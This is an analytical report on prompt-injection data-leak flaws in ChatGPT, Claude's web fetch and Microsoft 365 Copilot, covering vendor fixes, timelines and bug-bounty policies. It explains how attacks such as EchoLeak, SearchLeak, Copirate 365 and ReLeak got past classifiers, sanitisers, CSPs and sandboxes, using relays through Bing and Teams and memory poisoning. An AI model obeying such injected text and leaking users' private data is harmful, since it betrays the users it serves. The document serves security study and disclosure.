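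OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites but rejected it, partly because of redirects, which Tenable had exploited on bing.com. Rehberger's use of a storage account illustrates another problem, which OpenAI does not mention in the post: the owner of a trusted domain may rent space on it to strangers. Requiring an exact match with an indexed address handles both problems well. An address with newly attached data will not be in the index, whoever owns the domain. If an indexed address redirects, the operator of the next site learns little more than that someone opened it.

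The other reason was that strict lists produce too many warnings. This objection also applies, at least partly, to the public-address check. Pages published an hour ago, private documents and links containing a personal code are mostly harmless, but the crawler will not have recorded them. OpenAI doesn't say what share of addresses fail the check. There are probably fewer warnings than these examples suggest because, as far as Rehberger can tell, ChatGPT also accepts an address that the user enters in the chat.

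OpenAI guarantees only that the check prevents an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". This does not cover leaks that happen after the user sees a warning and clicks anyway, or data that leaves by another route, such as a message the assistant sends. OpenAI adds in the post that the check does not make a page's content trustworthy or keep a site from manipulating the user. The stranger's email could therefore still cause ChatGPT to give Ana a false summary, even if the check stopped the picture from loading.

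Rehberger called the check "a significant improvement" but did not consider the problem solved. An outsider can still learn something by seeing which indexed addresses ChatGPT opens, within the limits of any allow-list, and he noted that OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper. He expected that an attacker could go well beyond one page per character by teaching the model a vocabulary of thousands of pages. This is a prediction about the design, since he had not tested the current version.

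Anthropic's Claude had a gap much like the one behind ZombieAgent. Its web-fetch tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or that an earlier search or fetch had returned, so Claude could not attach private data to an address. Willison tried the tool in September 2025 and concluded it could not be used for exfiltration, though Anthropic's documentation warned of a residual risk. In July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a way to exfiltrate data with it. Paul built a site whose pages linked to further pages letter by letter, and Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer through the links it followed. The rule allowed this because each address came from a page Claude had already fetched. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. It paid Paul no bounty, saying its own staff had already identified the flaw. The new rule is stricter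 than OpenAI's in one respect, because Claude can't follow a link from a fetched page even if the link is well known. But Claude can still open search results, so an outsider who gets enough pages into the search engine may be able to extract small amounts of data.

### Features that the check did not cover

Rehberger's last concern was that other developers at OpenAI might not know about the check or use it in the features they build. PromptArmor, a security company, had already found an example in the API log viewer, a page on OpenAI's site where developers can read the conversations from their own apps.

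PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* demonstrates the flaw with a mock banking app that checks customers' identities. An injection in text from the web made the model write an image address containing the customer's data. The app's output filter blocked the response and flagged the conversation for review. When a developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer displayed the image, and the browser sent the customer's data to the attacker.

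The app's filter had worked, but its alarm led a developer to open the response somewhere without one. Apps that removed images with a sanitiser or a CSP had the same problem. A user who saw a strangely empty answer might give it a thumbs-down, which sent it to a developer for review. PromptArmor found that such images also loaded in the screens for previewing chats, assistants and agents under development, and in a starter app that OpenAI gives to developers.

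PromptArmor reported the flaw on November 17, 2025 and answered questions about it over the following week. On December 4 Bugcrowd closed the report as "not applicable". OpenAI had not seen it, because Bugcrowd assesses reports first. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and reopened the report on January 22, 2026, six days before its post on the public-address check. OpenAI said a fix was on the way. The post is about what ChatGPT and its agents retrieve, but a developer could easily have assumed that it also applied to the log viewer.

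The check also does not affect data that leaves by a different channel. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) reports one such channel in ChatGPT's environment for running code.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that switches off features that could send data out, so ChatGPT no longer has to check individual addresses. OpenAI introduced it on February 13, 2026 for Enterprise and similar plans, and began extending it to personal accounts on June 4. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the restrictions as deterministic. In this mode, ChatGPT reads web pages only from a cache, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network, and it does not show images from the web. The mode also disables Deep Research, Agent Mode, file downloads and network access for code in Canvas (a workspace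 for editing documents and code).

The cache prevents the small leak that the public-address check still allows. If ChatGPT reads a stored copy of an indexed page, the page's owner receives no request and so learns nothing from ChatGPT's choice of page. However, search results may be out of date or missing, and the user loses some of the product's most useful features. OpenAI recommends the mode only for people and organisations with sensitive data.

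OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* does not promise that the setting prevents all data leaks. The mode does not affect conversation sharing or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and OpenAI advises them against allowing app actions that write data anywhere a malicious person might see it. Injected instructions in an uploaded file or a cached page can still change ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also warns of risk from "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", and researchers found such a combination within the year.

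In the same month that Lockdown Mode appeared, ChatGPT gained a preview for web pages written in a chat. The preview runs the page's code, which may come from a stranger if the user opens a shared chat or custom GPT. ChatGPT therefore displays the page in a sandbox, an area of the screen that the browser isolates from the rest of the app. The page can contact outside servers only if the user approves.

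Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point, which also sells security products, found that popup windows could escape from this sandbox. Duggan (2026) explains in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* that ChatGPT had replaced the browser's function for opening windows with a version that asked for approval, but code in the preview could still access the original. The browser would have blocked the window if the sandbox had forbidden popups, but the sandbox allowed them and let them run without its restrictions. A popup could then contact any server, even in Lockdown Mode.

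The consequences were worst in an older desktop app, ChatGPT Classic, where popups opened without a click. A malicious custom GPT could send the whole conversation to an outsider while the user chatted with it. Popups could also display a fake update or login page, and the ChatGPT icon on the window made these more convincing. OpenAI told Check Point on September 18, 2026 that it had withdrawn both permissions. The fix was sound because the browser itself now blocks the popups, and the code in the preview can't undo that. Check Point repeated the attack, found it no longer worked, and published its report on November 5. Check Point does not say when it first reported the flaw or how long the permissions had been in place.

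The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) quotes Check Point's view that security controls for AI are only as strong as the application around them. This seems right, because the attack sent chats out through the preview, which Lockdown Mode's limits on browsing and images did not cover.

### The shared-link flaw of October 2026

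A month after the popup fix, the security firm Parameter reported a different flaw in the same preview. An outsider could take control of a user's account if the user just opened a shared ChatGPT conversation. Goyal (2026) writes in *Do the Math* that the research began with the question of what the preview's code could still communicate with.

If the shared conversation also contained an interactive graph, ChatGPT loaded a maths library into its main page, outside the preview's sandbox. The library accepted messages from any part of the page without checking their source, and those messages could contain HTML. Code in the preview could therefore insert its own HTML into the main page, where the browser treated it as part of chatgpt.com.

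ChatGPT's CSP should have been the next barrier. It blocked scripts written directly into the page but allowed scripts from a handful of sites, including YouTube, and the researchers found a YouTube service that would return code they chose. The mistake resembles the one with bing.com in 2024, when OpenAI also trusted a well-known site that passed on something an outsider controlled.

Once running, the code could list and read the user's private chats and act on the user's behalf. Parameter tested this only between test accounts and did not report any real attacks. An early version of the attack required one click on the preview button, and a later one opened the preview automatically. The attack did not require the model to follow an injected instruction, so a prompt injection classifier would not have stopped it.

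Parameter reported the flaw on October 18. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its priority from P2 to P1, the most serious category, and fixed both current versions of its website by October 26. The fixed versions reject the messages that the attack relied on. This was a better fix than blocking YouTube alone, which would have left the preview able to insert HTML into the main page, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). OpenAI paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considered rather low for such a serious flaw.

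### How much a case record can show

The table lists how long OpenAI took over each flaw, as far as the published dates allow.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image leak | Early April 2023 | December 2023, partly and only in the web app | About 8 months |
| Trusted domains with readable logs | October 2024 | About August 2025 | About 10 months |
| Redirects through bing.com | December 10, 2024 | No date published; still open on March 4, 2025 | At least 12 weeks |
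| ShadowLeak | June 18, 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| ZombieAgent | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025 | About 3 months |
| API log viewer | November 17, 2025 | Under way on January 22, 2026 | At least 9 weeks |
| Popups from the preview | No date published | September 18, 2026 | Unknown |
| Shared link | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 | 8 days |

The difference in difficulty between the two fixes could explain most of the difference in time, so the times are weak evidence that OpenAI has become faster. The shared-link flaw was an ordinary web security bug with a well-known remedy, and it exposed whole accounts. The public-address check required OpenAI to build and maintain an index of the web.

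A case record is good evidence that a particular fix was incomplete. ZombieAgent worked after OpenAI had fixed ShadowLeak, and that one demonstration is enough to show that the August rule did not prevent leaks through addresses. The rule failed because Babo's attack did not alter any address.

The failure rate of OpenAI's fixes can't be estimated from the public record. Researchers report the bypasses they find but rarely their failed attempts. They also return to weaknesses they have found before, as Rehberger did with url_safe and Radware with leaks through addresses. OpenAI has presumably fixed many other flaws that its own staff found, as Anthropic says it did with web fetch, but the public doesn't know how many there were or how well those fixes have held. For example, five bypassed fixes would be a failure rate of 50% if OpenAI had made ten fixes in all, but 5% if it had made a hundred.

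ChatGPT attracts many researchers because it has a very large number of users. A product with a shorter record may have had fewer people looking for flaws, so the length of this record does not mean ChatGPT is less safe than its competitors.

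## The record of fixes in Microsoft Copilot, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft has published CVEs for most of the recent leaks in its chat products, which makes them easier to date than OpenAI's. It is harder to tell which product a fix covers. More than 80 products now have the name Copilot, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, and the assistant in Word can behave differently from the one in Excel or on the web. Varonis and Cato Networks, which both sell security products, found most of the flaws described here, and Rehberger found the others.

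### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft made its first fix of this kind in Bing Chat, the forerunner of Copilot. In April 2023, Rehberger reported that the chatbot could leak a conversation by displaying an image, the same weakness he reported to OpenAI. In May, Microsoft added a CSP header that stopped the browser from loading images from an outsider's server. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address the weakness, and many others followed.

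This fix protected only pages served with the header, and only if no permitted site would pass data on to someone else. It also didn't cover links, and in 2024 Rehberger leaked data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through a link with hidden characters in its address.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a single attack that got past three of Microsoft 365 Copilot's defences. The security company Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft had fixed it by May, and Aim disclosed it publicly in June. The attack closely resembled Ana's case, as both used an email from outside and put private data in the address of an image.

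The XPIA classifier was the first defence to fail. Aim had addressed the instructions to the human recipient, so the email resembled normal business correspondence, which a classifier that relies on wording can't easily flag.

The second defence redacted outside links and images, but it missed those written in reference-style Markdown, which the program that displayed the answer supported.

The CSP then worked as Microsoft had configured it, allowing requests to Microsoft's own services. One of these, a Teams proxy, would fetch an outside address on request. Reddy and Gujral identify this proxy as the last step of the attack. The browser contacted only Microsoft's server, which then contacted the outside address.

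Aim and Willison disagreed about how new EchoLeak was. Ravia (2025), writing for Aim in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, presents it as a new technique, "LLM Scope Violation", in which untrusted text makes a model reveal information from outside its intended context. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison seems right about the basic pattern, because leaks of private data through image addresses were already known in 2023 and did not need a click either. Aim added a demonstration that three defences in a row could fail in a product that companies trust with their mail.

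Microsoft has not said which of the three it changed. Ravia reports that Aim disclosed several attack chains, so fixing only one form of Markdown would probably not have been enough. The Teams proxy has the widest consequences, because any other way of getting an image into an answer could also have used it.

### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis found a sanitiser that recognised dangerous HTML but acted too late. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published on June 15, describes three weaknesses in the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The attack required all three, and the user had to click a link.

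The first weakness was that Copilot treated the query in its search page's web address as instructions to follow. Many search pages accept queries this way so that people can bookmark or share a search. Varonis calls the attack parameter-to-prompt injection. A stranger could send a user a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and clicking it would make Copilot search the user's mailbox with the user's own permissions.

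Most defences against indirect injection check retrieved emails and files. They would have had little to check here, because the stranger's text arrived in the place meant for Ana's request. Copilot presumably did not mark it as outside text either. Anti-phishing tools tended to let the link through because they trust Microsoft's domain.

The second weakness was the timing of the sanitiser. Microsoft had foreseen that the model might write HTML, and its sanitiser put the answer into a code block, which makes a browser show tags as plain text and not act on them. But the sanitiser ran only after the model had finished. While the answer was streaming, the app gave the raw HTML to the browser, and the browser requested an image as soon as it had read the tag. In Ana's case the events would come in this order:

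1. Copilot finds the message about Heron and begins its answer.
2. The answer includes an image tag, with "heron" in the address.
3. Ana's browser reads the tag and sends the request.
4. Copilot finishes the answer.
5. The sanitiser turns the tag into harmless text on Ana's screen.

Varonis calls this a race condition, which usually means that the result depends on small differences in timing. Here the sanitiser was unlikely to act in time, because it could not start until the whole answer was complete. A tester who looked only at the finished answer would have seen the sanitiser working correctly.

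The request still had to get past the CSP, which blocked images from unlisted servers but allowed every site under bing.com. Bing has a feature that finds pictures similar to one at an address the user supplies, and Bing's own server fetches the picture from that address. The browser therefore sent a permitted request to Bing, and Bing contacted the stranger's server using an address that contained the word "heron". This is an old kind of flaw called server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets someone else's server to make a request.

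A relay like this removes most of the benefit of an allow-list. When a permitted service will fetch any address, the model can write the data directly into the address instead of encoding it in a choice among fixed addresses. An address with 100 freely chosen letters and digits can hold 100 × log2 36, or about 517 bits, so a 128-bit encryption key fits into 25 characters of a single request.

Microsoft could have stopped SearchLeak by repairing any one of the three weaknesses, but each repair would leave something different open.

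| Repair | What it would stop | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user before running a query from a link | Attacks that start with a link | Injections in emails and files |
| Neutralise HTML before the browser receives it | Images written as HTML tags | Images in a notation that the app itself converts |
| Stop the Bing feature from fetching outside addresses for Copilot's pages | Leaks through that feature | Other permitted services that fetch addresses |

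Microsoft's June 4 advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), does not specify how Microsoft fixed the flaw. It classifies the flaw as command injection, in which a program treats data as a command. That classification best fits the query in the link, and the advisory mentions neither Bing nor the streaming of answers. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, reported no exploitation, and told customers that it had "fully mitigated" the problem and that they did not need to do anything. SearchLeak could be fully mitigated even if two of its three weaknesses remained.

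Varonis recommends sanitising the answer when it is displayed, and checking every site on a CSP's list for features that fetch user-supplied addresses. Both measures would help against other attacks too. A CSP can permit a single folder on a site, so a vendor may be able to allow only the part that serves pictures, although browsers ignore the folder after a redirect. Varonis also advises users to inspect links before clicking, but this would help less because the link did lead to Microsoft, and few people read a long query at the end of an address.

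### Reprompt, Copirate 365 and CoSnitch

Before SearchLeak, Varonis had used a link to give instructions to Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in an attack called Reprompt. Published accounts disagree about Reprompt's date, and Varonis's article on SearchLeak does not give one, so only the order of the two discoveries is clear. Varonis was surprised that the technique also worked in the enterprise product. It is unclear whether Microsoft had fixed the consumer version by then. If it had, someone could have checked whether other Copilots accepted queries in the same way.

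Copirate 365 is Rehberger's name for a set of flaws he reported in autumn 2025. The table lists its two main parts separately because Microsoft fixed them at different times.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Layer that failed | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | No confirmed date | No confirmed date | Handling of queries in links | Not explained |
| Copirate 365: leak through fonts | October 16, 2025 | March 5, 2026 | HTML sanitiser and CSP | Not explained |
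| Copirate 365: changes to memory | Autumn 2025 | December 2025 | Control over what Copilot stores | Probably model training and input filtering |
| CoSnitch | No confirmed date | By August 19, 2026 | Handling of links, and control over memory | A server-side fix, not explained further |

Copirate 365 began in September or October 2025, when Rehberger noticed a new feature that let Copilot display a preview of a web page it had written. The sanitiser for this preview deleted image tags, but it left requests for background pictures and fonts in the page's style sheet, the part that controls its appearance. These requests also load outside files, and a font's address can carry private data just as an image's can.

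The CSP should have blocked these requests, but a CSP has separate lists of allowed sources for different kinds of file, and Copilot's list for fonts was even more permissive than its list for images. The lists also differed between the web pages hosting Copilot. Embrace The Red describes entries for customer-controlled storage and Microsoft's test systems, and some containing what looked like employees' user names. Rehberger concluded that the CSP "is not a reliable security boundary in Copilot". The evidence supports this for the pages he examined. It's a criticism of how Microsoft maintained the lists, since a short list with a clear owner could work much better.

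As a further safeguard, the preview stayed closed until the user opened it, but injected text could get Copilot to open it instead. In one demonstration, the user only had to open a shared Word document and greet Copilot, which then searched for an email and leaked its contents. The attack worked in the desktop and web versions of Word and in Excel.

In the other part of Copirate 365, injected text in a document could add lasting instructions to Copilot's long-term memory, so that Copilot would leak passwords the user mentioned in later conversations. Microsoft reported this fixed in December 2025, while the route through fonts stayed open until March. Rehberger thinks Microsoft fixed it in December by training the model further and blocking more suspicious input. Both measures make an attack less likely but don't rule it out. If an injection had still reached the memory, the user's employer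 would have had trouble finding out, because memory changes left no entries in the audit log, according to Microsoft's documentation as late as April 2026.

Microsoft fixed the flaw described in the main report 20 weeks after disclosure. It opened a case within two days and reproduced the flaw within four weeks, so most of the delay came after it knew the attack worked. It may have needed that time because the feature appeared in so many apps, but it has not explained the delay.

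Rehberger found similar problems in consumer Copilot. In the version built into the Edge browser, an injection could make Copilot open a web address containing the user's stored memories. When he tried again in 2026, Copilot consistently blocked the document with the injection. Microsoft told him it had been able to reproduce the attack a few months earlier but no longer could. Microsoft most likely added or improved an input filter, which might miss a differently worded document.

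CoSnitch combined malicious links with lasting changes to memory. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026 that Varonis had used them to get past Copilot's guardrails, and that Microsoft had patched the flaw on its servers. The flaw's identifier, CVE-2026-24301, is two numbers away from that of Copirate 365. Microsoft may therefore have reserved both at about the same time, months before CoSnitch became public, but identifiers are weak evidence of dates.

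### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The team was by then part of Cato Networks, which had acquired Aim Security in September 2025. All three attacks began with an email that the user did not have to open. When the user asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions.

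The XPIA classifier failed each time. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot did not carry out direct commands from the email, but it could follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. EchoLeak had got past the classifier in much the same way 18 months earlier.

The three attacks differed in how the data left.

| Route | What contacted the outsider | Layer that failed | Fixed |
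|---|---|---|---|
| Code run by Copilot | Copilot's code interpreter | Network isolation | September 17, 2026 |
| Files written by Copilot | Microsoft's background file processing | Control over links in saved files | November 11, 2026 |
| Image in an answer | Bing | Control over image addresses | November 15, 2026 |

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) matches the routes to the dates. Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the code route and 12 to 16 weeks to fix the other two. Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers. Nobody outside the company has described the changes in enough detail to show how broad they are.

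The most surprising failure was in the code interpreter, which lets Copilot run small programs in a sandbox, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, points out that Microsoft's documentation guaranteed that no traffic could enter or leave such a sandbox, but Cato's researchers sent data from it directly to an outside server. This deterministic defence failed because it was not implemented as described. Agents that companies build with Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected them.

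The route through files avoided the checks on Copilot's answer. Copilot wrote a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with private data in its address, and saved it to the user's cloud storage. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and followed the link. In Cato's tests, the request arrived between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file, according to Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026). The answer the user saw could have been accurate and contained no link for an output filter to redact.

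### The second leak through Bing

The image route looks very similar to the last step of SearchLeak. In both attacks, the user's browser loaded an image, and Bing passed the data to an outside server. If both attacks used the same Bing feature, Microsoft's June fix was incomplete, or a later change undid it. If Cato found a different Bing feature, its attack was a new variant.

SearchLeak used Bing's search by image, but the public accounts do not show whether ReLeak used the same feature. Antipov calls ReLeak's channel similar without naming the feature, and Faisal, Punto Informatico and Pixel Magazine do not name it either. The official CVE record might have helped, but two of the three ReLeak identifiers, apparently including the one for Bing, had no public record when Cato published.

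Cato sent its first report nearly eight weeks after Microsoft declared SearchLeak fully mitigated in its advisory. Either Microsoft had never fully removed Bing's ability to fetch outside addresses, or the ability had come back.

The differences between the attacks also suggest how the June fix could have missed this route. SearchLeak arrived in a link and relied on raw HTML. ReLeak arrived in an email and used a Markdown image, which Copilot's app renders as part of its normal operation. If Microsoft stopped SearchLeak by changing how it handled queries in links, or by neutralising HTML earlier, that fix would not have affected ReLeak. Blocking every Bing service from fetching addresses for Copilot would have stopped both attacks.

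So it is fair to conclude that Microsoft did not remove the general weakness in June, but we can't tell whether it left the same hole open until someone identifies the Bing feature in ReLeak.

### The complaint of too little progress

Cato's researchers wrote that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, according to Faisal. Microsoft does not appear to have answered this criticism. Its only known response is the fixes and an advisory that requires no action from customers. Faisal attributes the statement that no customers were affected to Microsoft in one place and to Cato in another. Other sources support only the attribution to Cato.

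Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if customers doubt Microsoft's. Its complaint is still partly justified. EchoLeak showed in early 2025 that a Microsoft service on the CSP's list could pass data to an outsider. A review of every listed service that fetches addresses could have found the Bing feature before Varonis did. That review would have taken a lot of work, given the long and inconsistent lists Rehberger described, but it would not have required new research.

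On the other hand, Copilot did much more in 2026 than in early 2025. The HTML preview, the saved files and the code interpreter each gave it another way to contact the outside world, so three new flaws can appear even if every earlier fix holds. None of the researchers reported that the original EchoLeak attack had started working again. Microsoft also fixed the code interpreter fairly quickly and has been more open than in 2024, when it did not answer Rehberger's question about the hidden-character fix.

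The number may also have risen because tools for finding flaws have improved. Antipov describes how Cato's researchers supervised AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Rehberger used Copilot itself to help find gaps in the preview's sanitiser, and Varonis found CoSnitch by questioning Copilot about how it worked. An increase in reports may therefore reflect more searching as well as weaker defences. But attackers can use the same methods, so this should not reassure Microsoft's customers much.

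### Requests from Microsoft's own servers

The flaws differ more in how the injection arrived than in how data left. The table covers those whose route is public in enough detail.

| Flaw | What contacted the outsider's server | Could a CSP on Copilot's page stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | The user's browser | Yes, and Microsoft added one |
| EchoLeak | A Teams proxy | Only by blocking the proxy |
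| Copirate 365, through fonts | The user's browser | Yes, with a stricter list for fonts |
| SearchLeak | Bing's search by image | Only by blocking that feature |
| ReLeak, image | A Bing service | Only by blocking that service |
| ReLeak, file | Background file processing | No |
| ReLeak, code | The code interpreter | No |

In five of the seven cases, a Microsoft server made the request that reached the outsider, and a CSP can't block requests made by a server. A CSP can stop the browser from contacting the relay, but Microsoft had put its own services on the allowlist, presumably because Copilot needed them to load legitimate images. Even a domain that Microsoft fully controls can host a service that makes requests on an outsider's behalf.

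The second recurring problem is that a sanitiser and the program after it treated the same answer differently. In EchoLeak, they interpreted a form of Markdown differently. In Copirate 365, the sanitiser deleted image tags but left style sheets, which the browser also acted on. In SearchLeak, both would have recognised the image, but the browser processed it first.

A check on outgoing requests at Microsoft's servers would address both problems better than another formatting rule for answers. Rehberger suggests that Microsoft check addresses against an index of public ones, as ChatGPT does. He does not think Copilot does this yet. In SearchLeak, the full address of the request to Bing included the stolen data, so it would not have been in the index and the image would not have loaded. The same should be true of EchoLeak, and of Copirate 365 if the check also covered fonts. For the other two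 ReLeak routes, Microsoft would have to apply the check to its background file processing and keep the code interpreter offline, as it had promised.

None of the researchers reported that criminals had used these flaws. Microsoft's advisory marks SearchLeak as not exploited, and Cato knew of no real attacks with ReLeak when it published. Microsoft's statement is somewhat stronger evidence than Cato's, because requests through Bing or a Teams proxy may leave traces in Microsoft's logs, which Cato cannot read. But Microsoft does not explain in the advisory how it searched or how far back its logs go, and to a customer, a leak through a permitted Microsoft service would look much like normal traffic.

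## What disclosure policies and public advisories record

A vendor has to accept that a report describes a real flaw before fixing it. Many vendors state which reports they accept in a disclosure policy or in the rules of a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for valid reports. After the fix, the vendor decides whether to publish an advisory and how much detail to include.

### A survey of 264 vendors

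In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, published at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of flaws. They took the companies from nine product lists by the market research firm Gartner, which cover coding assistants and data platforms as well as model providers and chat apps. They searched for each company's policy on bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which websites use to explain how to report a flaw. They found 168 policy documents. For the other 96 companies (36%), they found no reporting channel, not even an email address.

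The researchers divided the documents into 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and legal protection, and searched them for AI terms. Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The researchers sorted 422 passages from these companies' policies by theme. To test the categories, two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the categories were fairly clear.

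The policies contained 140 mentions of particular kinds of AI flaw as in or out of scope. The table shows some of them.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
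| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These counts are more reliable than the paper's percentages, which are sometimes inconsistent. For example, the paper gives the share for hallucination as both 17% and 14%. The counts are small, though, so if one vendor changed its position on prompt injection, that category's share would shift by seven percentage points.

The categories overlap. The leak in Ana's case is a prompt injection that also gives a stranger access to her data. A researcher who reported it as a data access flaw would have had a better chance of having the report accepted under these policies. Piao and colleagues observe that vendors accept AI flaws most readily when the policy defines them by the security rule they break.

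Of the vendors in the study, 46 explain how to report AI flaws and 115 have policies that do not address them. The remaining 103 either have no reporting channel or, in seven cases, explicitly refuse such reports. A vendor whose policy does not mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has such a policy but has fixed a prompt injection that let an outsider run code. The 18% figure therefore measures the share of vendors with clear rules, and a larger share may fix AI flaws in practice.

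The researchers considered nine vendors the most supportive of reports of AI issues, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. They placed OpenAI among eight that directed AI issues to a separate channel without rewards. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and the study followed policies only until August 2025.

### Comparison with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with 260 papers from four security conferences. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them. More than half of the papers studied technical attacks on models, such as poisoning training data. Vendors and researchers therefore had similar priorities, which did not match the pattern of incidents.

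This is weak evidence that vendors have the wrong priorities. The researchers acknowledge that the database depends on news reports and public submissions. Anyone can photograph an offensive answer and post it, but users may not notice a leak through an invisible image, and the vendor may fix it without announcing it. Bug reports are also poorly suited to misinformation, since correcting one false answer does little about the others.

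The researchers conclude that vendors addressed AI flaws later than academics did. The first academic attack that copied a model through its answers appeared in 2016, and the first vendors to put such attacks in scope were Google and Microsoft in 2023. The dates for prompt injection are less reliable. The paper says the software company Asana accepted reports of it in 2020, but gives two different months, and the term only came into use in 2022.

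### Reasons for exclusion, and the case against them

Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because the reporter could not show enough impact, and seven did so because the model was behaving as expected. Five gave as a reason that they could not reproduce the results, four accepted the risk as low, and two, including OpenAI, argued that nobody could patch the flaw directly.

Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain Google's reasons in more detail in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. They write that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who attempts it. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and there may be infinitely many. Closely related models can behave differently, which makes any AI flaw harder to reproduce. When a reported attack fails, Google's staff can't tell whether the report is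 wrong or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts.

The main argument against these exclusions is that the result matters more than the mechanism. If a stranger obtains Ana's private data, the harm is the same whether the attack used a database command or a sentence in an email. This argument is convincing for prompt injection, but less so for a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear at the user who asked it to. However, a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions can harm people outside the conversation.

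The argument about patching applies to the model more than to the product. OpenAI limited leaks through addresses by checking the addresses, and Anthropic limited them by restricting which links Claude could follow. Neither company first had to make its model immune to injected instructions. Piao and colleagues conclude more harshly from the vendors' statements that these companies are selling products they admit they can never fix, or at least not directly.

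Some researchers want a separate process for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee that would also cover bias, validity and misuse. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Longpre and colleagues call for standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track content problems through a dedicated channel, though they don't argue that bounties should cover them.

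Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but an outsider often can't tell whether the model or Microsoft's software caused a failure. The relay would address this problem, though an extra channel could also lose reports, as Bugcrowd nearly did when it closed PromptArmor's report before OpenAI had seen it.

A wider scope also means more reports to check. In the first year of Google's AI rewards programme, about one in six of more than 140 reports led to a product change. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) says that on October 1, 2026, Google paused most of its separate bounty for open-source software until 2027 because automated submissions, most of them invalid, had increased. The AI programme remains open but could face the same problem.

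### The bounty rules of four vendors

The table compares the most recent public rules for the four companies' chat products.

| Vendor and date | Injection that harms another user | Jailbreaks and harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Accepted if it works at least half the time | Mostly excluded, with occasional private programmes |
| Google, October 2025 | Accepted if, for example, it steals email | Content problems go to the feedback button |
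| Anthropic, May 2026 | Not mentioned by name | Excluded, but a separate programme pays for universal jailbreaks |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot, April 2026 | Accepted if the impact is serious enough | Content problems go to a separate category of report |

OpenAI (2026) introduced a Safety Bug Bounty for reports of harmful behaviour that its older security bounty might not count as a vulnerability. It covers third-party text that makes an agent leak data or take a harmful action. The requirement that an attack work 50% of the time saves OpenAI's staff from investigating rare effects, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. If 1,000 people asked for a summary of an email containing an injection that works 10% of the time, about 100 of them would have data leaked. OpenAI does not state how many attempts it uses to measure the rate. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead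 directly to harm and have a specific remedy.

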